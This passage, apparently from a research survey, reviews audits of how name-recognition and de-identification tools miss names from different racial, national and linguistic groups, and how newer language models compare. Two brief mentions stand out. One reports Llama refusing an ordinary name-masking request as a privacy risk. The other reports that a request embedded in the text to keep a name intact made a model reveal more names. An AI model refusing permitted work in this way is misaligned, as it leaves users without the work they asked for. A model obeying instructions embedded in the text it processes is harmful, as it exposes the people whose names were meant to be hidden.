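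3. Insert the names into fixed templates, which are sentences or whole documents with a blank where a name belongs. Each group's names go into the same blanks.
4. Run the tool and calculate recall for each group.
5. Compare the groups, with confidence intervals around each figure.

An audit that uses name lists matched by frequency shows whether a tool recognizes equally common names from different groups equally well. But if one group's names are rarer in the text the tool was trained on, the tool will miss more of that group's names in practice, and matching hides that part of the difference. A researcher who wants to know how many participants' names a tool will miss needs unmatched lists as well.

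The confidence intervals are easy to get wrong. An audit can put 15 names into millions of sentences, and the interval becomes very narrow if the researcher counts every sentence as separate evidence. The audit still has only 15 names. Mishra, He and Belli (2020), in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, tested spaCy's large English model on 123 first names, and recall varied from name to name with a standard deviation of 24 points. The average over 15 such names has a standard error of roughly

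$$\frac{24}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 6 \text{ points,}$$

however many sentences contain them. A gap of a few points between two groups could therefore come from the choice of names.

### Sixteen name sets in hospital notes

The most detailed audit uses clinical notes, where a missed name can expose a patient. For *In the Name of Fairness* (2023), Xiao, Pollard and colleagues made 100 templates from the discharge records of a Massachusetts hospital group. The templates average nearly 13,000 characters and 3.5 different names each. They also built 16 sets of 20 first names and 20 surnames, which differ in gender, race, popularity and the decade in which the first names were popular. They filled every template ten times from each set, which gave 16,000 notes with 116,160 name mentions, and ran nine tools on the notes.

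Xiao and colleagues took first names from US Social Security records and surnames from the 2000 census, and used a dataset of mortgage applications to link first names to racial groups. The most popular names in the country all belonged mainly to White people, so the study compared White, Black, Asian and Hispanic names of medium popularity, ranked between 400th and 8,000th. This range is wide, so the four lists may still differ in popularity.

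They measured unequal treatment by the average distance between each group's recall, $R_g$, and the recall $R$ for all the groups together:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} |R_g - R|$$

The table converts their figures to percentages and percentage points.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Average gap, race | Largest gap, race | Average gap, popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 92.0 | 97.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
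| Microsoft Azure | 66.4 | 96.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| NeuroNER | 94.6 | 94.4 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| Amazon Comprehend Medical | 92.3 | 92.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Stanza | 67.8 | 88.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Google Cloud Data Loss Prevention | 60.9 | 86.9 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Philter | 22.7 | 79.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| MIST | 47.4 | 75.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| spaCy | 91.7 | 62.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

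The race gap was statistically significant for every tool except Philter. Philter, a rule-based program, performed similarly across all four groups, but it missed a fifth of the names in each and wrongly marked many other words as names. Flair had the highest recall and, after Philter, the smallest race gap, so accuracy and equal treatment did not conflict here. NeuroNER had a large gap despite its high overall score.

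NeuroNER's recall for Asian names was about 12 points lower than its average for the other three racial groups, as calculated from the gaps that Xiao and colleagues report. They show recall for each race only in a chart, but they give its distance from the overall average as a number. For NeuroNER, the four distances add up to about 18 points and the largest is 8.9. Each race contributes the same number of mentions, so the distances above and below the average cancel out, and a group with half the total must be alone on its side. The chart shows that this group is Asian names. By the same arithmetic, recall for the Amazon, Microsoft and Google services was 4 to 5 points higher for White and Hispanic names than for Black and Asian ones. MIST was an exception, with much higher recall on Asian names than Stanza or NeuroNER had.

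Differences by gender were smaller. Every tool did at least as well on women's names as on men's, and the average gap was at most 1.3 points. The decade in which a name was popular made a difference of 1 point or less.

Across the nine tools, average recall was higher for the rarest White names than for the Asian names of medium popularity. This suggests that rarity alone does not explain the tools' errors, but the way Xiao and colleagues measured popularity weakens the comparison. They counted it separately for each gender, and the rarest sets contain first names given to exactly five babies of that gender in the 2000s. Their examples for girls are Glenn, Lyle and Heath, which are rare as girls' names but certainly appear in the tools' training data as men's names. The surnames in the same sets, such as Lofft and Tamaro, are rarer overall.

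The reported standard errors, mostly 0.1 or 0.2 points, may be too small. They are about the size expected if every mention were independent, but each racial group has only 40 first names and 20 surnames. The 12-point gap for NeuroNER is large enough to be distinguishable from zero even with a wider interval, but a gap of 1 or 2 points may not be.

### Gaps that change direction with the tool

Systems did not always recognize white names best. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) tested Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud Data Loss Prevention and Microsoft's Presidio on 32 short templates taken from customer-service chats, such as "this was from" followed by a name. The names came from mortgage applications, New York City birth records for 2011 to 2018 and the membership of the US Congress. From the first two sources, they kept a first name only if more than 75% of the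 people with it belonged to the same racial or ethnic group. They also matched the mortgage names for frequency, using two lists because the Asian and Pacific Islander names were too rare to match with the Black and Hispanic ones.

The table shows the percentage of names each tool missed, so lower is better.

| Source | Group | Google | Amazon | Presidio | Number of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
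| Mortgages, list 1 | Black | 18.1 | 20.0 | 29.5 | 20 |
| Mortgages, list 1 | Hispanic | 12.4 | 28.4 | 24.7 | 172 |
| Mortgages, list 1 | White | 18.5 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 1,000 |
| Mortgages, list 2 | Asian and Pacific Islander | 51.2 | 38.2 | 29.2 | 441 |
| Mortgages, list 2 | White | 18.6 | 25.3 | 25.8 | 1,000 |
| New York births | Asian and Pacific Islander | 43.6 | 21.3 | 22.0 | 165 |
| New York births | Black | 56.3 | 28.9 | 32.6 | 226 |
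| New York births | Hispanic | 34.2 | 20.1 | 21.2 | 389 |
| New York births | White | 29.2 | 26.9 | 25.9 | 592 |
| Congress (full names) | Asian and Pacific Islander | 12.1 | 23.0 | 11.7 | 16 |
| Congress (full names) | Black | 9.7 | 15.2 | 9.5 | 56 |
| Congress (full names) | Hispanic | 8.3 | 13.9 | 9.4 | 48 |
| Congress (full names) | White and other | 6.7 | 12.1 | 7.7 | 419 |

On the first mortgage list, each tool did worst on a different group: Amazon on Hispanic names, Presidio on Black names and Google, by a small margin, on White names. Hispanic names were the easiest for Google. A gap between groups can also reverse from one list to another. Amazon missed Asian and Pacific Islander names far more often than White names in the mortgage data, but less often in the New York data. Mansfield and colleagues regard this variation as a strength of using several sources, since the lists cover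 people of different ages and places.

All three tools missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than White ones on the second mortgage list, although Presidio's difference was not significant. In the New York data, all three had their highest miss rate on Black names, and Google missed 62.8% of Black girls' names. Gender gaps again depended on the tool. Amazon did better on girls' names, Google did better on boys', and Presidio did about equally well on both.

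Miss rates were much lower for members of Congress, whom Mansfield and colleagues tested under their full names. They attribute this to the extra information in a surname. The members' fame may also have helped, since names like Dianne Feinstein's are common in the news text used to train recognizers. An interview participant who goes by a first name alone is more like the cases in the upper rows of the table.

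The significance tests in this audit compare the groups' average miss rates template by template. A significant gap for Black names on the first mortgage list therefore means that the gap held across the 32 templates for those 20 names. Other Black names might give a different figure.

Mishra and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested older English recognizers. They used 15 or 16 first names per group, taken from a well-known experiment on discrimination in hiring and from a list that an earlier project used to reduce bias in word vectors. The four categories were Black, White, Hispanic and Muslim, though they acknowledge that Muslim is not a race. The table gives recall on invented sentences such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash."

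| Names | CoreNLP | spaCy, large model | spaCy, small model | Tagger using ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 79.4 | 89.1 | 30.4 | 89.4 |
| Black men | 88.6 | 78.3 | 35.2 | 89.9 |
| Hispanic women | 86.3 | 83.8 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| Hispanic men | 86.3 | 81.5 | 46.3 | 86.0 |
| Muslim women | 87.5 | 82.9 | 42.9 | 81.3 |
| Muslim men | 94.8 | 82.9 | 49.8 | 92.7 |
| White women | 97.2 | 95.8 | 55.7 | 91.2 |
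| White men | 96.9 | 92.6 | 77.3 | 90.7 |

Mishra and colleagues tested six systems, and five of them recognised White names best. The exception was built on ELMo, which reads words letter by letter, and it did best on Muslim men's names. They call it the least biased, but its recall still varied by 11 points between groups. CoreNLP found Black men's names more often than Black women's, while spaCy's large model did the reverse. The groups are small, so differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain. The advantage for White names is more certain because it appeared in most of the systems and again in a second experiment with 289 real news sentences.

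*Accuracy is not all you need* reports that Danish models were fairly robust to the gender of a name, but that all of them performed significantly worse on Muslim names. Aarhus University's *New study* describes a comparison of ten Danish models on names grouped by both gender and majority or minority status. Only two, DaCy Large and ScandiNER, met the comparison's criteria for fairness.

### What makes a name hard to find

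Some names are also ordinary words or places. In the hospital notes, the two names that the tools missed most often were An Dizon and An Son, and the fifth was Cleveland Spikes. Mansfield and colleagues used a dictionary database to identify first names with another meaning in English. Tools missed 42% of these, compared with 24% of the rest. In both audits, this ambiguity caused errors for names in every group. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that language models can also fail on ambiguous names.

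Ambiguity does not fully explain the gaps between groups. Xiao and colleagues separately tested first names that have another meaning, such as Faith and Cliff for White people, Prince and Ivory for Black people, and Long and Young for Asian people. The ranking of the three groups stayed much the same for every tool except Stanza. But the test had only about five names per group, and the names were not equally ambiguous. "Can", one of the Asian names, is a far more common English word than "Cliff". Mansfield and colleagues found differences even between names with similar meanings. Averaged over the three tools, the miss rate was 60% lower for Joy, an Asian and Pacific Islander name in their data, than for Blessing, a Black one.

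Models also miss short names more often. Nearly all of the most frequently missed names on the second mortgage list were two letters long, such as My, In, Do and So. When Mansfield and colleagues compared names of the same length, Asian and Pacific Islander names still had higher miss rates than White and Hispanic names at almost every length.

A third cause is the training data. Mishra and colleagues counted how often the names on their lists occurred in the training set of CoNLL-2003, the English news dataset used to train many recognizers. White men's names appeared 148 times, Hispanic men's 89 times and White women's 17 times, while Black women's names did not appear. These counts fit the overall advantage of White names, but most systems recognized White women's names as well as White men's despite the far lower count. Pretraining text probably made up for the difference.

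Tools also rely more on the name itself than on the surrounding sentence. Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, replaced the names in English news with Indian or Vietnamese ones and found that a tagger labeled the newspaper Tien Phong a person even directly after "the Italian newspaper". Context still helps somewhat, since most tools in the hospital audit found a name more often when its usual gender agreed with nearby words such as "Mrs." or "son". Recall fell in long notes and in notes with many different names. Two of the hardest templates contained long medication histories, which give few clues that a name is coming.

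When Mishra and colleagues put all the text in lower case, as in some transcripts, CoreNLP found at most 6% of the names in any group and spaCy's large model at most 30%. The gaps between groups largely disappeared because both tools missed most names in every group.

### Names by country and English by region

Racial categories combine people whose names have little in common. Agarwal and colleagues grouped names by national origin instead. They took 20 common first names and 10 family names from each of the 15 most populous countries and replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test articles with one full name at a time. They tested BERT and two older taggers, one that reads whole words and one that also reads letters. The table shows word-level recall.

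| Names from | Word-based tagger | Word and letter tagger | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (common names) | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| India | 99.5 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Philippines | 97.9 | 98.9 | 94.7 |
| Ethiopia | 96.8 | 98.6 | 90.6 |
| Nigeria | 92.2 | 96.6 | 90.2 |
| United States (difficult names) | 87.4 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Indonesia | 84.6 | 91.0 | 85.8 |
| Vietnam | 78.2 | 78.5 | 84.2 |

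The "difficult" American names include Native American and African American names and names such as Madison and Brown that are also place names or ordinary words. BERT's precision hardly changed, so nearly all the loss came from missed names. BERT was the newest of the three taggers and the best on Vietnamese names, but it was worse than both older ones on Ethiopian, Nigerian and Filipino names, so a better average score did not mean a better score for every group. An "Asian" list would have combined Indian and Vietnamese names, on which BERT's recall differed by almost 15 points.

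Real articles from other countries differ in more than people's names. For *Do "English" Named Entity Recognizers work well on Global Englishes?* (2024), Shan, Bauer and colleagues collected 1,075 English news articles from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Indigenous news outlets in Oceania and Canada. Annotators in Ghana labelled the names, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They then trained recognizers on CoNLL-2003 alone, on the new articles alone, and on both. The figures below are the F1 scores of a Stanza recognizer built on the encoder RoBERTa.

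| Test text | Trained on CoNLL-2003 only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 92.5 | 92.0 |
| All the worldwide articles | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Asia | 85.2 | 92.3 |
| Latin America | 83.2 | 89.7 |
| Africa | 83.1 | 89.3 |
| Middle East | 82.8 | 88.7 |
| Indigenous Oceania and Canada | 76.1 | 87.3 |

F1 fell even more for ready-made tools. spaCy's larger model dropped from 91.7 on its usual test data to 76.3 on the worldwide articles, and its small model dropped from 84.5 to 57.2. Multilingual encoders trained on CoNLL-2003 also did worse on the worldwide articles, with XLM-R falling from 92.5 to 82.5 and mBERT from 92.1 to 81.4.

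Shan and colleagues' regional scores support their abstract's claim that losses were greatest in Oceania and Africa, but not its claim that performance was comparatively strong in the Middle East. Every model trained only on the standard datasets scored lower on the Middle East than on Africa. "Oceania" in the abstract refers to the Indigenous group, which also includes Canada.

Shan and colleagues also tested whether the losses came from the age of CoNLL-2003 or from a general shortage of training data. Adding news from 2020 raised the score on the worldwide articles only from 83.3 to 84.6, which suggests that age was not the main cause. The region of the added text also mattered. On the Asian test articles, adding Asian training text gave a score of 90.4, while adding a larger amount of text from all the other regions gave 88.5.

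Differences in annotation style, which they also consider, may explain more of the loss than they allow. A recognizer trained only on the worldwide articles lost even more in the opposite direction, with its F1 falling from 90.2 on those articles to 75.7 on CoNLL-2003. Its F1 there was still 94.9 for persons but only 63.1 for organizations. Some of the loss in both directions therefore probably reflects different rules for labelling organizations and other types rather than unfamiliar names. Unfamiliar names still matter, at least for older tools, since CoreNLP's F1 for persons dropped from 94.1 on CoNLL-2003 to 76.3 on the worldwide articles.

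For African languages and names, *Towards Inclusive NLP* proposes an African Entity Recognition Bias Index to measure differences in recognition between language groups, entity types, and social and cultural settings. Its abstract reports severe gaps for mBERT, XLM-R and other models but gives no scores.

### Training on more varied names

Xiao and colleagues tested whether further training would close the gaps. They filled 1,000 training texts with either 160 diverse names (ten from each of their 16 sets) or 160 of the most popular American names. The texts were clinical notes or Wikipedia articles. They tested each resulting model on the 100 hospital templates, using names that were not in its training texts. Gaps are again average distances in percentage points.

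| Training | spaCy: recall | spaCy: race gap | spaCy: popularity gap | NeuroNER: recall | NeuroNER: race gap | NeuroNER: popularity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 62.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 95.3 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Clinical notes, diverse names | 95.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 97.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Clinical notes, popular names | 73.7 | 9.4 | 12.7 | 86.5 | 6.5 | 11.8 |
| Wikipedia, diverse names | 83.0 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 94.3 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
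| Wikipedia, popular names | 49.2 | 5.9 | 32.6 | 77.7 | 6.2 | 32.4 |

Clinical text with diverse names gave the best recall for both tools and more than halved NeuroNER's race gap. Xiao and colleagues conclude that it significantly reduced the bias of both tools. That holds for spaCy's bias by name popularity, but its race gap changed by only 0.3 points, less than the standard error of 0.5. A gap of 2.4 points also matters more when a tool misses 5% of names than when it misses 38%.

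Training on popular names made the race gaps much larger and lowered NeuroNER's recall, so the choice of names matters more than the decision to train. A project that fine-tunes a recognizer on notes filled with common American names may make the tool less equal. The test names were new to the tools but came from the same 16 sets as the diverse training names, so these results do not show whether the improvement from training on diverse names would extend to groups outside those sets.

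Mishra and colleagues tried changing the word vectors instead of the training names, using vectors that their developers had already adjusted to remove gender and ethnic bias. The tagger built on these vectors found 96.4% of White men's names and 70.4% of Black women's, a wider gap than with ordinary vectors.

Shan and colleagues trained a recognizer on CoNLL-2003 and the worldwide articles together, and it scored within 1 to 2 points of a recognizer trained specifically for each test set. When they replaced CoNLL-2003 with OntoNotes, a mostly American collection, the gap reached about 2.5 points.

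### Tests of newer tools

All three audits by race tested software from before 2025, and developers have since replaced or updated much of it. The gaps found for Amazon, Google and Microsoft are from the 2022 and 2023 versions of their services and may no longer hold.

In the earliest re-test, reported in an appendix to the hospital audit, Xiao and colleagues gave the same 16,000 notes to a 2023 version of GPT-4. Its precision and recall were both 98.0%, its average race gap of 0.1 points was not significant, and it had almost no trouble with names that are also words. Small but significant gaps remained by gender (0.6 points) and by decade (0.7). The comparison slightly favours GPT-4 because the researchers asked it for a list of names and then searched the note for each one. A name listed once counted as found everywhere it appeared, whereas a tagger has to find each mention separately.

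Few similar tests have followed. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (February 2026) described comprehensive tests of language-model tools on gendered and culturally diverse identifiers as still lacking, and set out to examine how well such tools generalize across them. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tested current tools on 1,067 real American police reports. Presidio left at least one name readable in 71.3% of the reports and OpenAI's Privacy Filter in 66.6%, compared with 2.1% for the researchers' own tool, which uses a language model. The main results are not broken down by the group a name belongs to, so they don't show whose names the tools miss.

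### Objections to name-based groups

A name may be a poor guide to a person's identity. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, inferred the ethnicity of voters in Florida and North Carolina who had reported it themselves. The best language model was correct for 84.7% of them, compared with 68.2% for a standard method that combines surname and neighbourhood. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, warn that the usual tools for inferring race or gender from names misclassify the groups that diversity research most needs to measure.

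An audit avoids the hardest part of this problem, guessing each person's group, because it starts from names that mostly one group uses. Mansfield and colleagues accept that names are not a proxy for race or gender, but argue that if most people with a certain name belong to one group, and tools miss that name more often than names common in another group, then members of the first group face a greater privacy risk. Xiao and colleagues add that they use official categories only to monitor inequality and do not treat them as scientific truth.

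This reply justifies the comparison but does not make its result a measurement of the whole group. Many Black Americans have names that White Americans also use, and the audits leave those names out. Suppose a quarter of the Black participants in a study had names like those on the first mortgage list, which Presidio missed 29.5% of the time, and the rest had names that it missed 20% of the time, as it did White names. The overall miss rate for Black participants would be

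$$0.25 \times 29.5 + 0.75 \times 20.0 = 22.4\%,$$

a gap of 2.4 points instead of 9.5. For a group in which nearly everyone has a distinctive name, such as recent immigrants from Vietnam, the gap in the audit would apply almost in full.

The lists are also mostly American. Mansfield and colleagues note that the names they used belong almost exclusively to people born in the United States, and they found no first names strongly enough associated with Indigenous people in the mortgage data. Xiao and colleagues say that other countries need their own tests. They add that mortgage applicants are probably better off than average, so their audit found gaps even among the more privileged members of each group. The Danish results and the lists by country show that gaps also occur with names from outside the United States, but they don't measure how large the gaps are in, for example, Brazilian or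 Kenyan interviews.

The third objection is that templates are not natural text. If a researcher replaces the name Frank with Priya in a patient's note, the rest of the note still describes Frank. Mishra and colleagues answer that using identical sentences lets them attribute a difference to the name. Xiao and colleagues and Mansfield and colleagues made their templates from real documents. Xiao and colleagues also repeated their analysis with men's names only in men's notes and women's names only in women's, and the differences by race, popularity and decade remained.

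Researchers who swap names in ordinary text must first find the original names, which can be difficult. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), an audit of a search model, used an automatic recognizer to find them in one of its tests. Nearly half of the spans the recognizer marked as "person" were errors, so many of the swaps replaced something other than a person's name.

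## Language models and privacy filters as name detectors

The best recent language models find more names than most older tools, but they still miss unusual names more often than common ones. They may have closed the gaps that older taggers left between racial and ethnic groups. When Xiao and colleagues gave their hospital notes to GPT-4 in 2023, it found Black, White, Asian and Hispanic names almost equally well. In de-identification, one missed name can reveal who a person is, and even a model that misses few names can leave at least one in many documents.

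### Names that resemble other words

Most language models now find common names reliably. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (FAccT, June 2026) tested twelve models on 200 first names that were popular in the United States over the past century, and eleven of them found at least 96% of the names.

The harder part of the test, a dataset called AmBench, contains about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, an organization, a mineral, a bacterium or a medical syndrome. Albanir, a rare Brazilian name, is one letter from Albania, and the surname Adomite is one letter from the mineral adamite. The researchers removed any name that was also the exact name of a thing, so each remaining name should have a single correct label.

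GPT-4o then wrote two-sentence texts that make sense whether the blank is filled with the name of a person or a thing. In the paper's example, someone finds traces of Adomite at a work site and adds that "the culprit" probably left after a few days. Two people checked that both readings were plausible, and the researchers kept five texts for each kind of name, which gave about 60,000 test items. The table shows recall for six of the language models and two other tools, Flair and the commercial product PrivateAI.

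| Model | Place | Organization | Syndrome | Mineral | Bacterium | All, weighted mean | All, plain mean | Common US names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.996 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.991 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.993 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.974 |
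| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.981 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.962 |
| Flair | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.965 |
| PrivateAI | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.995 |

GPT-5-mini had an overall recall of 0.86 and GPT-5 had 0.72, compared with 0.97 or more on common American names. These overall figures are averages weighted by the number of names of each kind. With every kind weighted equally, recall falls to 0.82 for GPT-5-mini and 0.62 for GPT-5. GPT-5 found only 12% of the mineral-like names, but this barely lowers its weighted score because those names make up a small part of the collection.

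Flair, an older tagger, did better than GPT-5 and GPT-4o and produced no false alarms. It also had the highest recall in Xiao and colleagues' audit of hospital notes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had the highest weighted recall, at 0.87, but 4.5% of the names it reported were wrong and it found only 86.5% of the common names.

Some of these errors would do little harm in de-identification. Models usually labelled company-like names as organizations, and a tool that masks organizations as well as people would still hide them. But models often omitted mineral-like names from their answers, and those names would stay in the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash also recognised at least 10% of the names in each category as people in some texts and not in others, so a tool built on it might mask a participant's name on one page and leave it on the next.

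Some of the test items are hard for people too. When the researchers showed 204 volunteers a set of names that models often got wrong, the volunteers recognised 66% of them as people, compared with 97% of common names. They also mistook 40% of the places, companies and other things for people. The researchers argue that untrained volunteers are a poor standard for privacy tools, and that a reader would at least notice a proper name in so short a text. Still, AmBench is best read as a worst case, since an interview usually gives more clues about who someone is than two deliberately ambiguous sentences.

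Newer models did better, but the gains varied by family. Google's models improved from 0.59 with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.81 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash reached 0.92 to 0.93 with no false alarms. OpenAI's main models improved only from 0.69 with GPT-4o to 0.72 with GPT-5, and the smaller GPT-5-mini beat both. Neither size nor release date reliably predicts how many names a model will find.

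Better prompts also improved recall. The researchers first added an instruction to consider whether any unusual phrase could be a name. Recall rose from 0.86 to 0.88 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.78 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stayed at 0.84 for gpt-oss-20B. They then added a worked example, which raised the three scores to 0.92, 0.95 and 0.87. But the example closely resembled the test items, and the researchers call it a "cheat". The smaller gains from the general instruction better indicate what a researcher could achieve without knowing which names the model will miss.

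Instructions in the text can make a model more likely to reveal names. In simulated conversations run through Clio, Anthropic's system for summarizing how people use its models, a user's request to keep a name intact raised the average share of summaries that revealed an ambiguous name from 3.9% to 18.2%.

Usernames pose a related problem in studies of online forums. GPT-5-mini found 87% of the usernames of the most active Reddit accounts, but only 37% of those that look like ordinary hyphenated phrases, such as "day-of-the-dog".

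### Text in other languages

AmBench's texts are all in English. REDACT, which Vats and colleagues released in June 2026, covers 25 languages in nine scripts, and language models did best there too. When overlaps were counted as correct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 0.636 and GPT-4.1 had 0.597, ahead of the Privacy Filter and GLiNER, while Presidio had 0.195. The language models were also much better at finding partial identifiers, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84% of these and Presidio found 2%.

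In the paper's appendix, which charts F1 by language, the two language models score highest and Presidio lowest in all 25 languages, while GLiNER and the Privacy Filter swap places in a few. The ranking looks stable, but the size of each gap is uncertain because the test has only 40 records per language. If each record counted as one independent observation, a percentage measured on 40 records would have a margin of error of up to 15 points. Records contain an average of 24 pieces of personal information, spread across 51 types, so each language has an average of about 19 examples per type.

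A language model also wrote all of the text, and Vats and colleagues have not yet measured whether detectors rank the same way on real documents. Their annotators used Claude Opus 4.6 to help list the forms that names and numbers can take, which may have slightly favoured the Claude model among the detectors. The 25 languages include two varieties each of French, Portuguese and Chinese. Hindi is the only one from South Asia, and none are from sub-Saharan Africa.

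Every detector was weak at identifying the parts of names. REDACT's labels mark a full name and, within it, the given name and the family name. The labels for these parts failed the benchmark's own quality check because they were less reliable for names with patronymics, compound surnames or an unusual order. Some of the errors on such names may therefore come from the labels, so the benchmark can't show how well a tool handles the naming systems that cause trouble elsewhere.

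A hybrid system can find more personal information than a language model alone, though not necessarily more names. Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, tested 13 combinations of language and country, including Polish, Hindi, Vietnamese and the Arabic of the United Arab Emirates. GPT-4o, prompted without examples, found 43.7% of the personal information, and a set of fine-tuned recognizers found 36.2%. A hybrid that added hand-written patterns for items such as national identity numbers found 60.5%. The comparison is unfair to the recognizers, which label only a few general types of information, while the test has more than 300. The hybrid relied on GPT-4o for names, so much of its advantage probably came from detecting numbers.

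Specialized filters are improving as well. *Meddies-PII* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.739 to 0.880 in twelve languages, the highest of the filters compared in each language, with weaker results in Korean and Japanese. On its developers' own benchmark, the filter scored 0.878 and the Privacy Filter scored 0.540. Both sets of scores cover all kinds of personal information, not only names.

For languages with very little text, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Ilinykh and Szawerna (2025), in *I Need More Context and an English Translation*, tested three small open models on 170 sentences in Komi, a group of Uralic languages spoken in northern Russia, and on English and Polish translations of them. They read the answers rather than calculating scores, and found that the models did best in English and worst in Komi. Gemma often mistook Komi for Russian or Udmurt, translated the text into English,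 or asked for more context instead of answering. Llama rarely answered because it treated the request as a privacy risk. A program that treats a refusal as "no names found" would leave the whole text unmasked.

The names themselves also affected masking, even in the English translations. Mistral masked Mary, Peter and Jane, but left Svezhov, Petya and Sasha in the text.

### Foreign names in English notes

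Many studies of diverse populations use English documents that contain names from elsewhere. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* therefore kept American hospital notes in English but replaced their identifiers, including names, addresses and phone numbers, with invented ones from five other cultures. The table shows recall.

| Model | US | Mandarin | Spanish | Hindi | French | Bengali |
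|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Public clinical tagger (obi-deid-bert) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on US identifiers | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on all traditions except the one tested | – | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

BERT found almost all the identifiers when they were American, like those in its training data, but its recall fell by 16 to 24 points when they were not. Llama's recall hardly changed. However, Llama also masked a lot of harmless text, with a precision of 0.75 on the American notes, and it processed about 10 words per second, compared with about 2,000 for BERT.

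The last row shows that BERT, after training on notes with identifiers from several traditions, found at least 98% of the identifiers from a tradition absent from its training data, so the problem is not BERT itself. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that clinical notes filled with diverse names are good training data. However, the same software generated all the invented identifiers, sometimes from a small pool, and the notes all came from one hospital dataset, so real names in another kind of document may be harder to find. Differences between men's and women's names were mostly below 5 points.

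### Longer documents

Hospitals have tested some of the newest models on their notes, which are longer and messier than benchmark sentences. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of eight language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 found 93.1%, compared with 80.1% for a specialized tagger and 75.9% for a Stanford system running without its usual list of patients' details.

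Dates made up 72% of those identifiers, so the overall figure is a poor measure of name detection. Sonnet's recall on names alone was 0.928, and it rose to 0.971 when the prompt also described identifiers specific to the hospital, such as staff names beside their credentials. Palacios and colleagues wrote this longer prompt after studying Sonnet's errors on the same notes, so the gain on new notes may be smaller. The longer prompt lowered MiniMax M2.5's recall by 14 points.

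The models also masked 414 terms that the annotators had not marked. An expert examined 49 of these and confirmed that all were real identifiers. Relabelling ten notes added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. Nearly all the additions were hospital or building names, and only nine were names of people. A study that measures recall against human labels alone can therefore overestimate how completely identifiers were removed from its documents, because the tool and the annotators may have missed the same ones.

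Local models can now do similar work without sending text to another company. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, tested a new toolkit that ran on one workstation and combined hand-written patterns, a clinical tagger and Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The toolkit masks everything that any of its detectors marks and returns no text if a detector fails, which avoids the problem of refusals. On nursing notes, it found 98.9% of identifiers, compared with 96.1% for a tagger from Stanford and Penn. On discharge summaries, the figures were 95.3% and 73.8%.

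Almost all of the second gap came from names in places where simple rules could not determine what kind of identifier belonged there. "Dr." before a blank, for example, is a cue for a surname, but many names have no such cue. The Stanford and Penn tagger found 40.7% of the names without one, and Burkin's toolkit found 89.2%. Both found more than 99% of the other identifiers. Interview participants often mention relatives and neighbours without a title, so the advantage of language models may be large in interviews too. However, the toolkit also produced more false alarms, as only about 54% of what it masked in the nursing notes was an identifier. Burkin both developed and tested the toolkit, but set the main comparisons in advance.

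Asking a model to check its own work did not help. When Burkin had Gemma review its own findings, precision rose 3.3 points, but Gemma discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 setups in which models worked in several passes or checked one another, and none had a higher F1 than a single pass with a good prompt.

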